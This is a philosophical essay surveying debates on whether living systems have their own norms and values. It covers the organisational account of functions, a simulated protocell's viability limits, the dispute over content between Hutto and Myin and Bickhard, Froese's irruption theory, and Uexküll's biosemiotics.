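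Jonas tried to derive inwardness from metabolism. An organism has to take in some substances and avoid others, and he thought it could do this only if its surroundings could affect it inwardly. A candle is a counterexample, since it takes oxygen from the air and leaves the argon.

Jonas also argued, as the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains, that purposiveness must be fundamental in nature, because human beings are wholly natural and have purposes that affect what they do. Human purpose is legitimate evidence, but these premises show only that nature contains purposes where it contains human beings. The commentary *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) concludes that neither Jonas's inference nor Maturana's can solve the problem, and recommends a closer analysis of our basic experience of being alive.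 Such an analysis could improve our concept of need, but it could not show whether a bacterium has needs.

### Functions without Jonas

Matteo Mossio, Cristián Saborido and Alvaro Moreno had already tried to explain biological norms without appealing to experience. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), they proposed that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain a system's organisation and that organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it brings oxygen and nutrients to the body's cells, and the body in turn keeps the heart in repair. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno also require the system to be differentiated, meaning that it produces several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

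Later versions of the account rely on what its defenders call closure of constraints, which *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains in detail. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged while the process lasts. Blood vessels channel the flow of blood, and an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed by it. Over a longer time, however, enzymes decay, and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, have to build new ones. Ribosomes also wear out, and they use energy and materials from reactions that enzymes speed up. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on others in the set for its upkeep and contributes to the upkeep of others. The system is closed only with respect to its constraints, since matter and energy constantly flow through it.

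Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. Skin acts as a constraint over an afternoon because it controls how much water the body loses, but its own material is replaced over about a month. A river's bank also channels the water, and the water reshapes the bank, but the river does not produce the rock or the rain. If we counted every mutual influence as closure, almost everything would have it.

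Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017) that closure yields purpose. A heart is still there today partly because of what it did yesterday, so its effects help explain why it exists, which a thing's effects ordinarily don't. The goal of the whole system is the set of conditions it must meet through its own activity to exist. Mossio and Bich write, in a passage quoted in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, that for biological systems "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". An organism also depends on prey and shelter, but it usually doesn't make these, so they are not among its goals in this sense.

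The norm is then supposed to follow from the goal. Saborido and Moreno hold that an organism should behave in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist". This is the weak point, and in 2023 Luca Corti criticised the argument's reliance on what would otherwise happen. An engine will seize up without oil, but it ought to have oil only if it ought to run. Mossio and Bich can answer that an organism's activity produces the organism, whereas an engine's running doesn't produce the engine. This is a good reason to say that the standard, if there is one, belongs to the organism and not to a user, but it doesn't show that ceasing to exist is a failure. To show that, they would have to argue that self-production makes continued existence a standard, and Weber and Varela relied on Jonas for that step.

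Sachs is more optimistic. He thinks Jonas was right about feedback but wrong to conclude that no circular process could explain need. The regulator in the torpedo corrects its course but does not build or repair the torpedo. Closure of constraints is a different kind of circular process, and he thinks it explains, without any phenomenology, how the organism depends on its surroundings and is also partly independent of them. He therefore advises enactive theorists to follow the organisational account when they do science, and to use Jonas with great care if at all. This is sound advice about method, because biologists can check which enzymes depend on which ribosomes. But they can agree about all these dependencies and still disagree about whether the cell has a stake in them.

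### Ancestors again

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that the organisational account is really a historical one. Some traits do nothing for their bearer but a great deal for the next generation. A male animal would survive without sperm, so sperm seem to have no function by the standard of self-maintenance. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno had answered in 2011 that parent and offspring can be treated as one organisation that maintains itself across generations, and that sperm contribute to that organisation. Artiga and Martínez replied that sperm then have their function because earlier sperm did something that explains why there are sperm today, which is almost exactly what Millikan had said in 1984.

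Mossio and Saborido replied the same year that their critics had misunderstood closure. In their view, closure is a pattern of dependence that we can describe without regard to time. A trait has a function because of its place in that pattern, so it does not matter that some of the dependencies take days and others a generation.

This works for the heart, because its earlier beats helped maintain its own cells. A frog made by lightning would have a heart with a function as soon as its organs supported one another, even though it had no parents. The reply is less convincing for sperm. A sperm cell exists because another sperm cell fertilised an egg years earlier, not because of anything it did itself, and leaving the time out of the description doesn't change that. So Artiga and Martínez seem to be right about reproduction, but their conclusion does not extend to every function. The enlarged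 system also explains why so much of a salmon's body serves its journey upriver. But the spawning then serves a lineage, which still doesn't settle whether it is good for the fish.

Garson objected in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) that the account gives functions to too many things. Suppose a doctor hears an odd sound in a patient's heartbeat, finds a dangerous defect and has it repaired. The sound has helped keep the patient alive, and because he is alive, his heart goes on making sounds. Yet we would not say that making that sound is a function of his heart.

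A defender could exclude the odd heart sound by requiring that the benefit come about inside the organism, without a doctor's help. But a baby's cry keeps the baby alive only because somebody else hears it, and crying surely has a function. Requiring that the trait be a lasting structure that channels some process would exclude the sound, but it may exclude the cry too. Garson examined three ways of avoiding the objection and found that each either failed or had too serious a drawback. Millikan's theory handles both cases easily, since crying helped the ancestors of today's babies and odd heart sounds did not help the ancestors of today's patients. It therefore seems hard to decide which effects are functions without appealing to history. This is less of a problem for an account of value, because the sound was good for the patient whatever we say about its function.

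### The whole without an idea of the whole

Defenders of the organisational account often cite Kant as their forerunner, though he denied that anyone could find purposes in nature itself. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains how they can draw the opposite conclusion from a similar description. Mossio and his colleagues keep Kant's condition that the parts produce one another, but they take a part's dependence on the whole to be simply its dependence on the rest of the network. A heart depends on the whole body because it depends on the lungs, the vessels and the blood, and these depend on the heart. The whole can therefore shape its parts without the prior idea of it that Kant thought necessary.

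This removes Kant's main reason for treating purpose as something the observer supplies, at least for the upkeep of a grown organism. Kant also used the idea of the whole to tell when an organism has developed wrongly, since the laws of physics account for a healthy chick and a malformed one equally well. On the organisational account, the malformed chick has gone wrong if it cannot maintain itself. A butterfly that is male on one side and female on the other has not gone wrong if it keeps itself alive, even though someone with a fixed idea of the species might see it as a monster.

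Organisms that change their form are more of a problem. An organisation in which every part depends on every other can absorb small disturbances, but if one part fails completely, the others fail with it. Real organisms can do more, because some of their parts regulate the rest. When food is short, for example, these parts switch the cell from one set of reactions to another. Regulation can also take apart the organisation it belongs to, as when a tadpole loses its gills and tail and becomes a frog. If the tadpole's goal were to stay as it is, metamorphosis would be bad for it.

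Bich and Derek Skillings answer that the goal at each stage is to stay viable at that stage, and that the tadpole's purpose is not to become a frog. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, what has to persist is a continuous causal process, and the organism's goals change along with its organisation. This account avoids any plan of the finished animal, but it gives up a standard that biologists use. A tadpole deprived of its thyroid gland doesn't turn into a frog, but it keeps growing and can live for a long time as a large tadpole. Little has gone wrong by the standard of its present viability, although any zoologist would say that its development has failed. A follower of Millikan can agree with the zoologist. Bich and Skillings could reply that the zoologist is only comparing this tadpole with others, and that reply may be correct if the question is what is good for the tadpole.

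### A protocell and its point of no return

Barandiaran and Egbert tried to show how a system could set its own norms by simulating one. In earlier models, the programmer usually set the boundary of viability, such as a minimum level of food. Other models had a metabolism that produced its own limits but no behaviour that responded to them. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to come from the metabolism, and then to see how behaviour related to them.

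Their metabolism has two ingredients. F stands for everything the protocell uses as food, and A for the chemicals that make up its metabolism. Two units of A can turn one unit of F into a third unit of A, and the reaction also runs backwards. In addition, A steadily decays into waste. The concentration of A changes at the rate

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A],

where the first term is the backward reaction, the second is production and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b at 0.45 and the other two constants at 1. If the food stays at a concentration of 1.4, the equation gives the following results.

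| Concentration of A | Rate of change | What happens if the food stays at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.18 | A falls to zero |
| 1.76 | 0 | The slightest disturbance sends it up or down |
| 2 | +0.20 | A rises to 7.57 |
| 9 | −7.0 | A falls to 7.57 |

The figure 1.76 is the point at which production just keeps pace with the losses, and nobody wrote it into the program. The precarious region lies below this point. Raising the food to 1.6 would be enough to make the protocell at 1.5 grow again. If the food stays below about 1.1, A falls to zero whatever its starting level.

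They also mark off a terminal region, where A has fallen so low that no change in the food could come fast enough. In a real cell, this might happen because the membrane limits how fast food can enter.

Metabolism establishes the norm in this model, and behaviour follows it or fails to. Barandiaran and Egbert take this distinction from the philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem. They made the protocell swim like *E. coli*, with a small random error in its measurements of the food. They then started three protocells at different distances from the richest spot. One began in the precarious region, swam the wrong way for a while, recovered, left the viable region once more and then returned to it. They wanted the model to allow for this kind of recoverable mistake.

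Another protocell swam towards the food but started too far away and died. It still followed the norm for much of its life, because only the direction of the effect counts. The region where its efforts could not have saved it is called futile. Unlike the terminal region, the futile region depends on how well the protocell swims and where the food is.

The protocell's swimming responds only to F, not to A, so it would swim the same way whether it was starving or full. The mechanism works because more food is always better in this world, but Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the protocell follows its norm blindly. They doubt that this is enough for agency, and suggest making the swimming depend on A as well. They also state that norms have no causal effect on the system. A norm is a fact about what would happen under various conditions and what would have to change for the system to survive.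 This agrees with Maturana's view that the structure alone produces the behavior, but they don't conclude that the norm is only the observer's addition.

Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single self-promoting reaction is not enough for biological individuality. They also chose constants that would give the system two stable states, and decided how the food was distributed and how the protocell swam. Most of these choices do little harm, because in a real cell chemistry would fix the constants. The choice of labels matters more. At a food level of 1.4, the equation has two stable states, one at 7.57 and one at zero, and the system tends towards either of them in the same sense. Calling one "living" and the other "dead" adds something that the equation does not contain. An equation of much the same form could describe a fire that goes out unless it reaches a certain size, with F as the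 fuel. We could then calculate how much fuel the fire "ought" to get to keep burning, but a firefighter would want it to get less.

Barandiaran and Egbert could reply that the two states are not equivalent, because at zero there is no longer a system for which anything could be good or bad. This is a good reason to measure from the system's survival if we are asking about the system's own norm, but it applies equally to the fire.

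### A flame, a hurricane and a cell

A candle flame easily passes the test of identification, because we can describe the melting, rising and burning of the wax without value terms. It also does fairly well on ownership. The person who lit the candle wanted light, but the temperature below which wax vapour stops burning does not depend on what anyone wants. However, the flame does not make or repair the wick or the wax. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude it because it is not differentiated. It doesn't produce several structures with different jobs, so it has no parts to which we could assign functions. This is a good reason to deny that anything in the flame has a function, but not obviously a reason to deny that a draught is bad for the flame as a whole.

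A hurricane is a harder case. Warm water evaporates from the sea, and the moist air rises. As the moisture condenses, it releases heat, which makes the air rise further and lowers the pressure at the surface. The low pressure draws in more air, and the wind increases evaporation. Nobody designed the storm or supplied its fuel. It has distinct parts, including a calm eye, a ring of thunderstorms around it, and an outflow of air at the top. It weakens over land or cold water, where it loses its supply of moisture.

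Identifying a hurricane is partly a matter of convention, since meteorologists use the name once the sustained wind reaches about 119 kilometres an hour, and nothing changes abruptly in the storm at that speed. But the loop of evaporation and wind exists before they name it. If we say that the storm's parts help to maintain one another, it would seem to satisfy the 2009 definition. A defender of the organisational account can answer that these parts belong to a single flow. A biochemist can take an enzyme out of a cell and it will speed up the same reaction in a test tube, but no one could take the eye out of a hurricane. A hurricane also has nothing that regulates it. The surrounding winds carry it over warm or cold water, and no part of it changes its course when the supply of heat falls.

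A living cell builds the enzymes and the membrane that its limits of viability depend on, and it can switch between sets of reactions when its food runs low. So it has the best claim of the three to a standard of its own, and we can state how it differs from the hurricane without using value terms. But this difference does not explain why value should begin with the cell. Someone could accept every fact about hurricanes and still hold that warm water is good for them, in the thin sense that it keeps them going. If we reject this because nothing matters to a hurricane, we are relying on the judgement that the organisational account was supposed to explain.

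## Whether survival norms can yield content and human values, from 2013

Even if enactive theorists are right that sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, people also have beliefs that can be false, practise the violin, and sometimes go on hunger strike. These seem quite unlike maintaining a supply of sugar, and since 2013 philosophers have argued about whether survival norms can give rise to them.

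### Responding without saying anything

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that biological norms do not by themselves produce content. According to Roberts's review of the book, they hold that only the most linguistically sophisticated kinds of perception and thought have content. They therefore oppose moderate enactivists as well as those who think of the mind as an information processor.

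Hutto and Myin's argument starts from the sense in which nature is full of information. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so a forester can work out the age by counting them. But the trunk does not represent the tree as being any particular age. If the tree grew no ring in a drought year, the forester's estimate will be wrong, but nothing in the trunk will be false. Content requires taking things to be a certain way when they might not be, and correlation alone does not do this. Hutto and Myin call the problem of getting from correlation to content the Hard Problem of Content. A review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2016) quotes this formulation: "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism".

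Teleosemantics was meant to close this gap by appealing to functions. Hutto and Myin agree that a history of selection can direct an animal's response at something, so that the response can miss its target. But they deny that missing makes the response false, just as a key that does not fit a lock fails at its function without being false. They conclude that basic minds, such as those of animals and infants, deal with the world without representing it. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they add that content requires public symbols and social practices of using them.

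Di Paolo and colleagues imagine a bacterium that swims up a gradient of saccharin. Its receptors respond to certain molecules, and this response spread because those molecules usually came with food, but this time there is no food. Hutto and Myin can say all of this without supposing that the bacterium took there to be sugar ahead, but they would have to reject the description of it as deceived.

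They seem to be right about the bacterium, because a false belief would not help explain anything it does. Their conclusion is harder to accept about monkeys. In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce, which they would normally eat. A monkey that lifted the cup would often leave the lettuce and search for the banana. It had no public symbols, but it behaved very much as if it had believed the banana was under the cup and found that it was not.

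### Anticipations that can be false

Bickhard has developed a theory of such expectations since the 1970s. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, compares it with the enactive approach, which began at about the same time and from similar ideas. He starts with a physical difference that could give rise to a difference between good and bad. An atom persists when isolated from everything else, but a candle flame does not, because it exists only as long as something keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Whatever helps do that, including the flame's own heat, serves a function for the flame. Bickhard therefore accepts that the first norms belong to things like flames, a consequence that embarrasses other theorists. He also holds that a thing's history has no bearing on whether something serves a function for it.

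A flame that is running out of wax can't change what it does, but a bacterium can keep swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumble in a new direction when it falls. Bickhard says that the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

An agent with alternatives must select among them, and a complex agent can do this only if something indicates what it can do in its present situation. Bickhard's example is that you can't open the fridge for a beer in the middle of a forest, so if something in you indicated that you could, it would be wrong. He takes this to be the simplest kind of truth and falsity. The indication concerns what would happen if you acted, and it does not resemble or encode the fridge. Bickhard agrees with most enactive criticisms of representation, but he thinks they rule out only theories that treat representations as encodings, which his does not.

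On this account, the bacterium in the saccharin could be wrong, because continuing to swim is appropriate only where it leads to food. But it is unclear what its mechanism anticipates, which is the old uncertainty about the frog and the fly applied to future events. If it anticipates that the concentration will keep rising, it is correct, since there is more saccharin ahead. If it anticipates nourishment, it is wrong, but the mechanism need not register that the nourishment never came.

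The uncertainty shrinks if the creature can respond when its anticipation fails. Suppose the bacterium's energy fell as it climbed the gradient, and the fall made it stop treating saccharin as a reason to swim on. This is plausible because *Escherichia coli* has a receptor called Aer that responds to the state of the cell's energy production. It would then make some sense to say that the bacterium had expected food. The monkey is a much better case, because it looks for what is missing.

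Hutto and Myin could still call this regulation without content, but the dispute is then largely about what should count as content. If content requires only a state that can be wrong, and that the creature can discover to be wrong, an animal can have it without language. Public symbols may well be necessary if the state must also represent the banana as a banana, and not just as the good thing under the cup. Bickhard admits that his indications do not look much like representations of objects, and he explains elsewhere how such representations could develop from them.

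### Being wrong by a public standard

Manuel Heras-Escribano, Jason Noble and Manuel de Pinedo made a more sweeping objection in 2015, that a solitary organism cannot be subject to norms at all. They drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can check his entries, and he has only his own impression that today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. Whatever seems right to him counts as right, so his entries cannot be correct or incorrect. They argued that an agent under a norm must be able to distinguish what is correct from what merely seems correct, and that it can learn this only by being corrected by others, as a child is after calling a fox a dog. Nobody corrects a bacterium in this way, so on this view it cannot be subject to norms.

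Enactivists reply that the bacterium's metabolism can provide the independent standard that the diarist lacks. The bacterium treats saccharin as food, but saccharin does not feed it, and its energy store will run down however it responds. The difference between what the bacterium does and what is good for it therefore does not depend on a community.

This reply answers the objection to the claim that things can go badly for bacteria, but the objection still succeeds against the claim that they follow rules. Following a rule involves more than doing better or worse by some standard. You also have to be able to treat your own performance as falling short of it, and a bacterium that starves in saccharin doesn't do that. The monkey again falls somewhere in between, since it corrects its expectation without anyone's help.

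One of the three, de Pinedo García, has since retracted the claim that it is inconsistent to apply norms to plants and non-social animals (*Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, 2020). His new position differs somewhat from the enactive one, because he thinks that normative words do not describe facts. To call a pond a better environment for a frog is to evaluate what the frog might do there. This is different from saying that the pond contains a lot of some protein, even if the protein is what makes it better. Similarly, to recognise something as an agent is to take an ethical stance towards it, which already includes commitments about what would be better or worse for it to find.

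De Pinedo García also considers a more modest view, that an organism is subject to norms simply because some things are better for it and others worse. He doubts that this could distinguish the living from the non-living, and the examples of the flame and the hurricane suggest that he is right. He instead distinguishes them by the stance we take towards them, which raises the question of ownership again. He denies that values are merely our projection. But frogs starved long before anyone existed to take a stance towards them, and it is hard to see what made starvation bad for them if its badness was neither a fact about frogs nor a projection.

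### A norm that only forbids

Even if viability provides a real norm, Barrett thinks it cannot explain most of what we value. An organism violates the norm only by leaving the conditions under which it can live, and the norm does not distinguish among states within those conditions. In Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field, for example, a system that is already viable needs no change in its surroundings to become viable. By this standard, someone barely getting by is doing as well as someone flourishing.

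Barrett argues that growth and innovation then become accidents. When something disturbs an organism, it reorganises until it is stable again. The norm requires nothing more, so if the new arrangement is richer than the old one, that is luck. In the 1920s, people in England noticed that small birds had begun to open milk bottles on doorsteps and drink the cream. Viability can explain why a hungry bird was looking for food, but not why its discovery was a gain rather than just a return to normal. It explains even less about someone who plays the piano after dinner because she enjoys it.

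A defender could answer that a larger store of food is better than a smaller one because it leaves a wider margin against starvation. This does introduce degrees within the viable region, but it values everything only for the safety it provides. The pianist uses up energy when she plays, and she would not think her playing was good only if it made her safer.

Barrett recognises that enactive theorists can't easily add a positive norm. They hold that an autonomous system sets its own norms, which seems to conflict with prescribing what it should become. The two conflict only if the prescription comes from outside the system. A pianist who takes up a harder piece, for example, sets that aim herself. But she can do so because she already cares about music, so her case doesn't explain how a creature that began with only the norm of survival could come to care about anything else.

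### Habits

Enactive theorists often begin their answer with habits. As Sepúlveda-Pedro (2020) describes in *Levels and Norm-Development*, an animal coordinates its movements with what it senses, and accomplishing a task reinforces that coordination. Patterns of coordination that depend on one another form clusters, which are our everyday habits. Together these habits make up a "sensorimotor self", with norms that differ from those of the living body.

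Explaining a pattern's persistence by its success at a task is a problem, because something must already have made the task worthwhile. Survival could make feeding worthwhile, but then no new value has appeared. Only the kind of value that the habit is supposed to explain could make playing the piano worthwhile.

The simulated robots in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* avoid this difficulty because nobody gives them a task. Roughly, a pattern of sensing and moving becomes stronger when the robot repeats it and fades when it does not, and habits emerge. The paper distinguishes solving a problem from having one. A self-driving car that takes you to a restaurant solves a problem, but the problem is your hunger, not the car's. The robots' habits are supposed to have a basic problem of their own, because each lasts only as long as the robot keeps enacting it.

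This derives a new standard without assuming any people who already have values. It is the clearest such case among the enactive extensions, but the standard is limited. Repetition entrenches nail-biting as well as it does violin playing, so the standard does not distinguish skills from tics. A habit "needs" repetition only in the sense that it would disappear without it, as a flame would without fuel. What is good for a habit also may not be good for the person who has it, as in the case of the smoker.

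Froese (2023) raises a further difficulty in *Irruption Theory*. A habit can explain why an animal keeps doing something, but not what moved it to start. Similarly, self-maintenance cannot supply the motive for creating a self, because there is not yet a self to maintain.

### Other people and their reasons

In 2007 De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended sense-making to encounters between people. In their example, two people meet in a narrow corridor and step to the same side to let each other pass, then both correct themselves and do it again. The encounter continues for a moment although both want it to end. So an interaction can sustain itself in a way neither participant intends, and we can describe how without using value terms.

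But the sidestepping is not good for anyone. It is a nuisance because both people already wanted to get down the corridor when they met. An interaction can change what people want, as a conversation often does, but this explains only how values change in people who already have some. Bickhard adds that people who coordinate with each other depend on what happened earlier. If I step left because you stepped right last time, I may be mistaken about what you will do. He concludes that the enactive account of interaction needs the representations it rejects.

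Most social norms are also older than the people who follow them. A tailor may feel that a sleeve is wrong and reach for her pins before she can say what the fault is, but she is judging it by her trade's standards. In the skilled intentionality framework, a related approach from ecological psychology, researchers start from such shared standards and study how individuals become attuned to them. Sepúlveda-Pedro argues that this framework makes the standards too fixed, and that enactive theorists fail to acknowledge that people always create norms against a background of existing ones.

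Sepúlveda-Pedro models the process on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of spatial levels. Merleau-Ponty discusses an experiment by Max Wertheimer in which a person sees a room only through a tilted mirror. The room looks slanted at first, but after a few minutes it looks upright. A new sense of up and down has replaced the old one, and Sepúlveda-Pedro thinks new norms develop out of old ones in a similar way.

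This is a plausible account of how tailoring changes from one generation to the next, but it can't explain the first norm, because on this account every norm needs an earlier one. The series could start with the norms of survival, which come with being alive. But then we would need to know how norms that only forbid starvation and the like could give rise to a norm about sleeves.

Dave Ward, who with Villalobos had earlier criticised the enactive view of purpose, thinks it is a mistake to look for human values in a separate layer on top of animal ones. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward (2025) uses Matthew Boyle's distinction between additive views, on which reason is a separate layer on top of the skills we share with other animals, and transformative views, on which reason changes those skills throughout.

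A baseball player can reach a falling ball without calculating where it will land. If she runs so that the ball appears to move through her field of view at a constant rate, she will arrive in time. Ward rejects Hubert Dreyfus's inference that such skills form a foundation that reasoning leaves unchanged. Once a child learns to give and ask for reasons, what she does without thinking also changes. The player may run as automatically as a dog after a frisbee, but she can take a coach's advice about her footwork, and a teammate can blame her for running into him. In Ward's account, growing up in a culture lets us communicate and negotiate the meanings our skills respond to.

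The hunger striker, for example, needs food as much as anyone and feels hungry, but her hunger has also become something she can refuse to satisfy, for a cause she can explain to others. If Ward is right, we need not show that her cause is a complicated form of survival, or that Barrett's pianist is keeping herself alive.

Ward does not derive these values from survival, however. The child acquires reasons from adults who already have them. This is not circular, because the adults had reasons first, but it leaves open how the first people with reasons came to have them. Hutto and Myin face the same question because they make content depend on public practices.

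### From care to ethics

Varela had already turned to ethics in the lectures published as *Ethical Know-How*, where he compared being good to having a skill. A person who sees someone slip on the ice usually reaches out a hand before considering whether she ought to. Later enactive writers have tried to explain what makes such acts valuable. They distinguish norms, which depend on the viability of a form of life, from values, which depend on whether an act expands or limits what people and communities can become.

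This is the kind of positive value Barrett was asking for. But it isn't obvious that more possibilities are always better. Learning to forge signatures also opens up possibilities, for an individual and perhaps for a whole gang. De Pinedo García revives an argument that G. E. Moore made in 1903 against defining "good" as "pleasurable". Even if we know that something is pleasurable, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, and the same is true of an act that opens up possibilities.

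The enactive writers accept much of this. They say that enaction is not a theory of ethics and does not settle which possibilities people should pursue. Communities have to work that out in their own circumstances. The restriction is sensible, but it means that enactive ethics starts from people who already care about how they live together. It offers less explanation of why there is anything to care about than of how people can become better at caring.

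### Whether values make any difference

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, grant that living beings find things meaningful because their existence is precarious, but ask what difference the meaning makes. If the physical processes in and around a bacterium determine every movement it makes, it would swim towards sugar whether or not the sugar was good for it. The sugar's value to the bacterium would be real but would have no effect on what the bacterium does.

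Froese and Taguchi distinguish three ways of finding a place for the mind in nature. Some theorists add representations to the physical processes. Enactive theorists usually identify the mind with the processes of brain, body and world. Froese and Taguchi propose to subtract something instead. On their view, an objective description of a living body is incomplete, and its physical state does not fully determine what happens next, even at the scale of the whole organism. Meaning could then affect behaviour without competing with a physical cause that is already sufficient.

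Froese later developed this proposal into irruption theory. He argues that Di Paolo and colleagues moved value from a part of the system to the whole, but still equated its role with that of a physical process. That process, he says, would have the same effects even if nobody called it value. He points to simulated chemistries that adapt to disturbances even though nothing in them monitors their viability.

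*Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* sets out the three axioms of irruption theory. The first is that an agent's motivations make a difference to the material processes behind its behaviour. The second is that how they do so cannot be measured. The third is that those processes do not fully determine what the agent does. Froese infers that the more an agent's motivations are involved, the less predictable its nervous system should be. Scientists can measure this unpredictability as entropy, and he takes the evidence linking action and consciousness to higher neural entropy as support.

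Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, turn the demand into a test by requiring that we could in principle tell by measurement whether a behaviour is directed at an end. We can't do this by pointing to a physiological process that already has a sufficient explanation in its own terms, because the end would then be superfluous. If a process in Sid's brain is enough to make him climb a hill, as the usual physicalist view holds, then his wanting to climb it adds nothing to the explanation. They admit that their own way of meeting this requirement is speculative.

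The requirement is probably too strict. The pressure in a boiler consists of molecules striking its walls, but engineers still treat the pressure as making a difference. Froese could answer that pressure is not a norm, and that he wants to know how the badness of a cell's falling sugar store can affect what the cell does, beyond the effect of the fall itself. But badness can help explain something without being a separate physical cause. Cells that swim away from what harms them tend to last longer than cells that don't, which helps explain why there are so many of them, even though each turn they make has a chemical cause.

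Unpredictability also seems unlikely to help. When *E. coli* tumbles, it sets off again in a largely random direction. It moves towards the sugar because of the regular part of its behaviour, which is that it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. The unpredictable part depends least on the sugar, so it is a poor place to look for the influence of the sugar's value.

Froese suggests that bursts of arbitrary change in neural activity can help a nervous system reorganise itself adaptively, as they do in some simulations. He does not claim that an agent directly controls these fluctuations. On this account, the motivation supplies only the disturbance, and the physical dynamics determine which of the resulting patterns last, so random noise from any other source would presumably work just as well.

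Two referees raised doubts in the reports published with *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*. One welcomed the revised concept of nature but said that indeterminism does not explain how reasons and norms can act as causes. The other could imagine an artificial agent that made its decisions by quantum chance and understood nothing. This referee also doubted that indeterminacy was necessary, because someone might be unable to act otherwise and still know why he was acting. Froese and Taguchi replied that they wanted a view of nature on which an intention could in principle move a body, and were not trying to explain how it does so.

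In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, Froese and two co-authors use irruption theory to ask whether people's subjective involvement makes their brains less synchronized. They place the theory's axioms close to libertarian theories of free will, which hold that prior causes do not determine free choices. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that the mind is a computer, presents irruption theory alongside Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in neurons. It describes Froese as asking how consciousness could have any effect in a system that is already conscious. Froese similarly says that he takes the presence of motivation for granted, so that his argument does not depend on any account of where it comes from.

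## The biosemiotic answer, from 1934 to the present

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll took the subject for granted, just as Froese takes motivation for granted. He held that every animal lives in a world of its own making, and in 1934 he explained this to general readers by describing the life of a tick. His work later became one of the two main sources of biosemiotics, the study of living processes as processes of signs and interpretation. Biosemioticians and enactive theorists both find meaning in every living thing, but biosemioticians begin with signs and enactive theorists with self-maintenance.

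### The tick

A mated female tick, which has no eyes, climbs a twig and waits for a mammal to pass underneath. Mammals' skin glands give off butyric acid, and when the smell reaches her, she lets go. If she lands in fur, the touch of the hairs makes her crawl about until she finds a bare patch, where the warmth of the skin makes her bore in and drink. Uexküll reported that a tick will also pierce an artificial membrane and drink whatever liquid is behind it, as long as the temperature is right.

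He described this as three turns of a "functional circle". In each turn, a feature of the mammal acts on the tick's senses, the tick acts on the mammal, and her action replaces that feature with another. For instance, when she falls into the fur, the touch of hairs replaces the smell. The mammal exists in the tick's *Umwelt*, the surroundings as they exist for her, only as smell, touch and warmth. *The circulation of meaning* (Zengiaro, 2023) emphasises that, on this view, an animal relates to the world only through such circles.

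Nothing so far requires a subject. A physiologist could describe three reflexes, each creating the conditions for the next, and Uexküll knew that many would. He asked whether the tick was a machine or the operator of a machine. He answered that even a reflex runs through living cells, each of which perceives and acts, so there are operators at every point. But this only moves the subject from the tick into her cells, without explaining what makes a cell an operator.

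In *How to make worlds with signs*, Brentari (2013) traces Uexküll's starting point to Kant. In the introduction to *Theoretical Biology*, Uexküll treats it as settled that objects are constructed by a subject. Biologists then have to find out what the body contributes to this construction and how other animals carry it out. Kant had argued for such a subject from features of human experience, but Uexküll extended the conclusion to ticks, whose experience nobody can argue from.

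His theory also has trouble explaining error. According to Brentari, Uexküll held that stimuli carry no information about where they come from. The nervous system replaces them with its own signs, and the animal has no independent way to check whether these signs match anything outside it. So a tick that drinks warm water through a membrane finds the same warmth there as on a dog. The water will not feed her, but that fact about the water and her body has no place in her world as Uexküll describes it.

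### Signs that need no person

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, the other main source of biosemiotics, offered a way to describe signs without assuming a Kantian subject. In his theory, a sign comes to stand for an object through an effect it produces, which he called the interpretant. *Coenzyme Autocatalytic Network on the Surface of Oil Microspheres as a Model for the Origin of Life* quotes a definition from a 1908 letter in which Peirce described this as an effect "upon a person". But he explained in the letter that he had mentioned a person only because he despaired of making his broader conception understood.

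Biosemioticians adopt the broader conception. The molecular biologist Hoffmeyer (2010), in *A Biosemiotic Approach to the Question of Meaning*, gives the example of an animal that flees from smoke. The smoke is the sign, danger is the object, and the flight is the interpretant. Smoke goes with fire whether or not animals are present, just as tree rings go with age, but it becomes a sign of danger only through an animal's response. The interpretant need not be a thought. When a bacterium swims towards a sweetener that can't feed it, *The Semiosis of “Side Effects” in Genetic Interventions* counts the swimming itself as the interpretant, so a biologist can observe the interpretant under a microscope.

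Peirce's scheme seems to provide the content that viability lacks, since smoke can stand for a danger that isn't there, but it doesn't specify what the object is in a given case. The animal might be responding to danger, to fire or simply to smoke, and it would run the same way each time. Naming the three terms does not remove this difficulty, which is the old one about the frog and the fly.

Hoffmeyer finds interpretation almost everywhere in biology. All the cells of a body carry the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use them differently, and he concludes that the cells interpret the genes differently. His other example is a bird that lures a fox away from her nest by pretending to have a broken wing. If she does this by instinct, she need not expect anything of the fox. But selection over many encounters has produced a general rule about how foxes behave, and Hoffmeyer calls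 this "evolutionary interpretation". That stretches the word too far, because a river that drops its stones upstream and its sand downstream also produces a general pattern out of countless single events, and nobody thinks the river has interpreted them.

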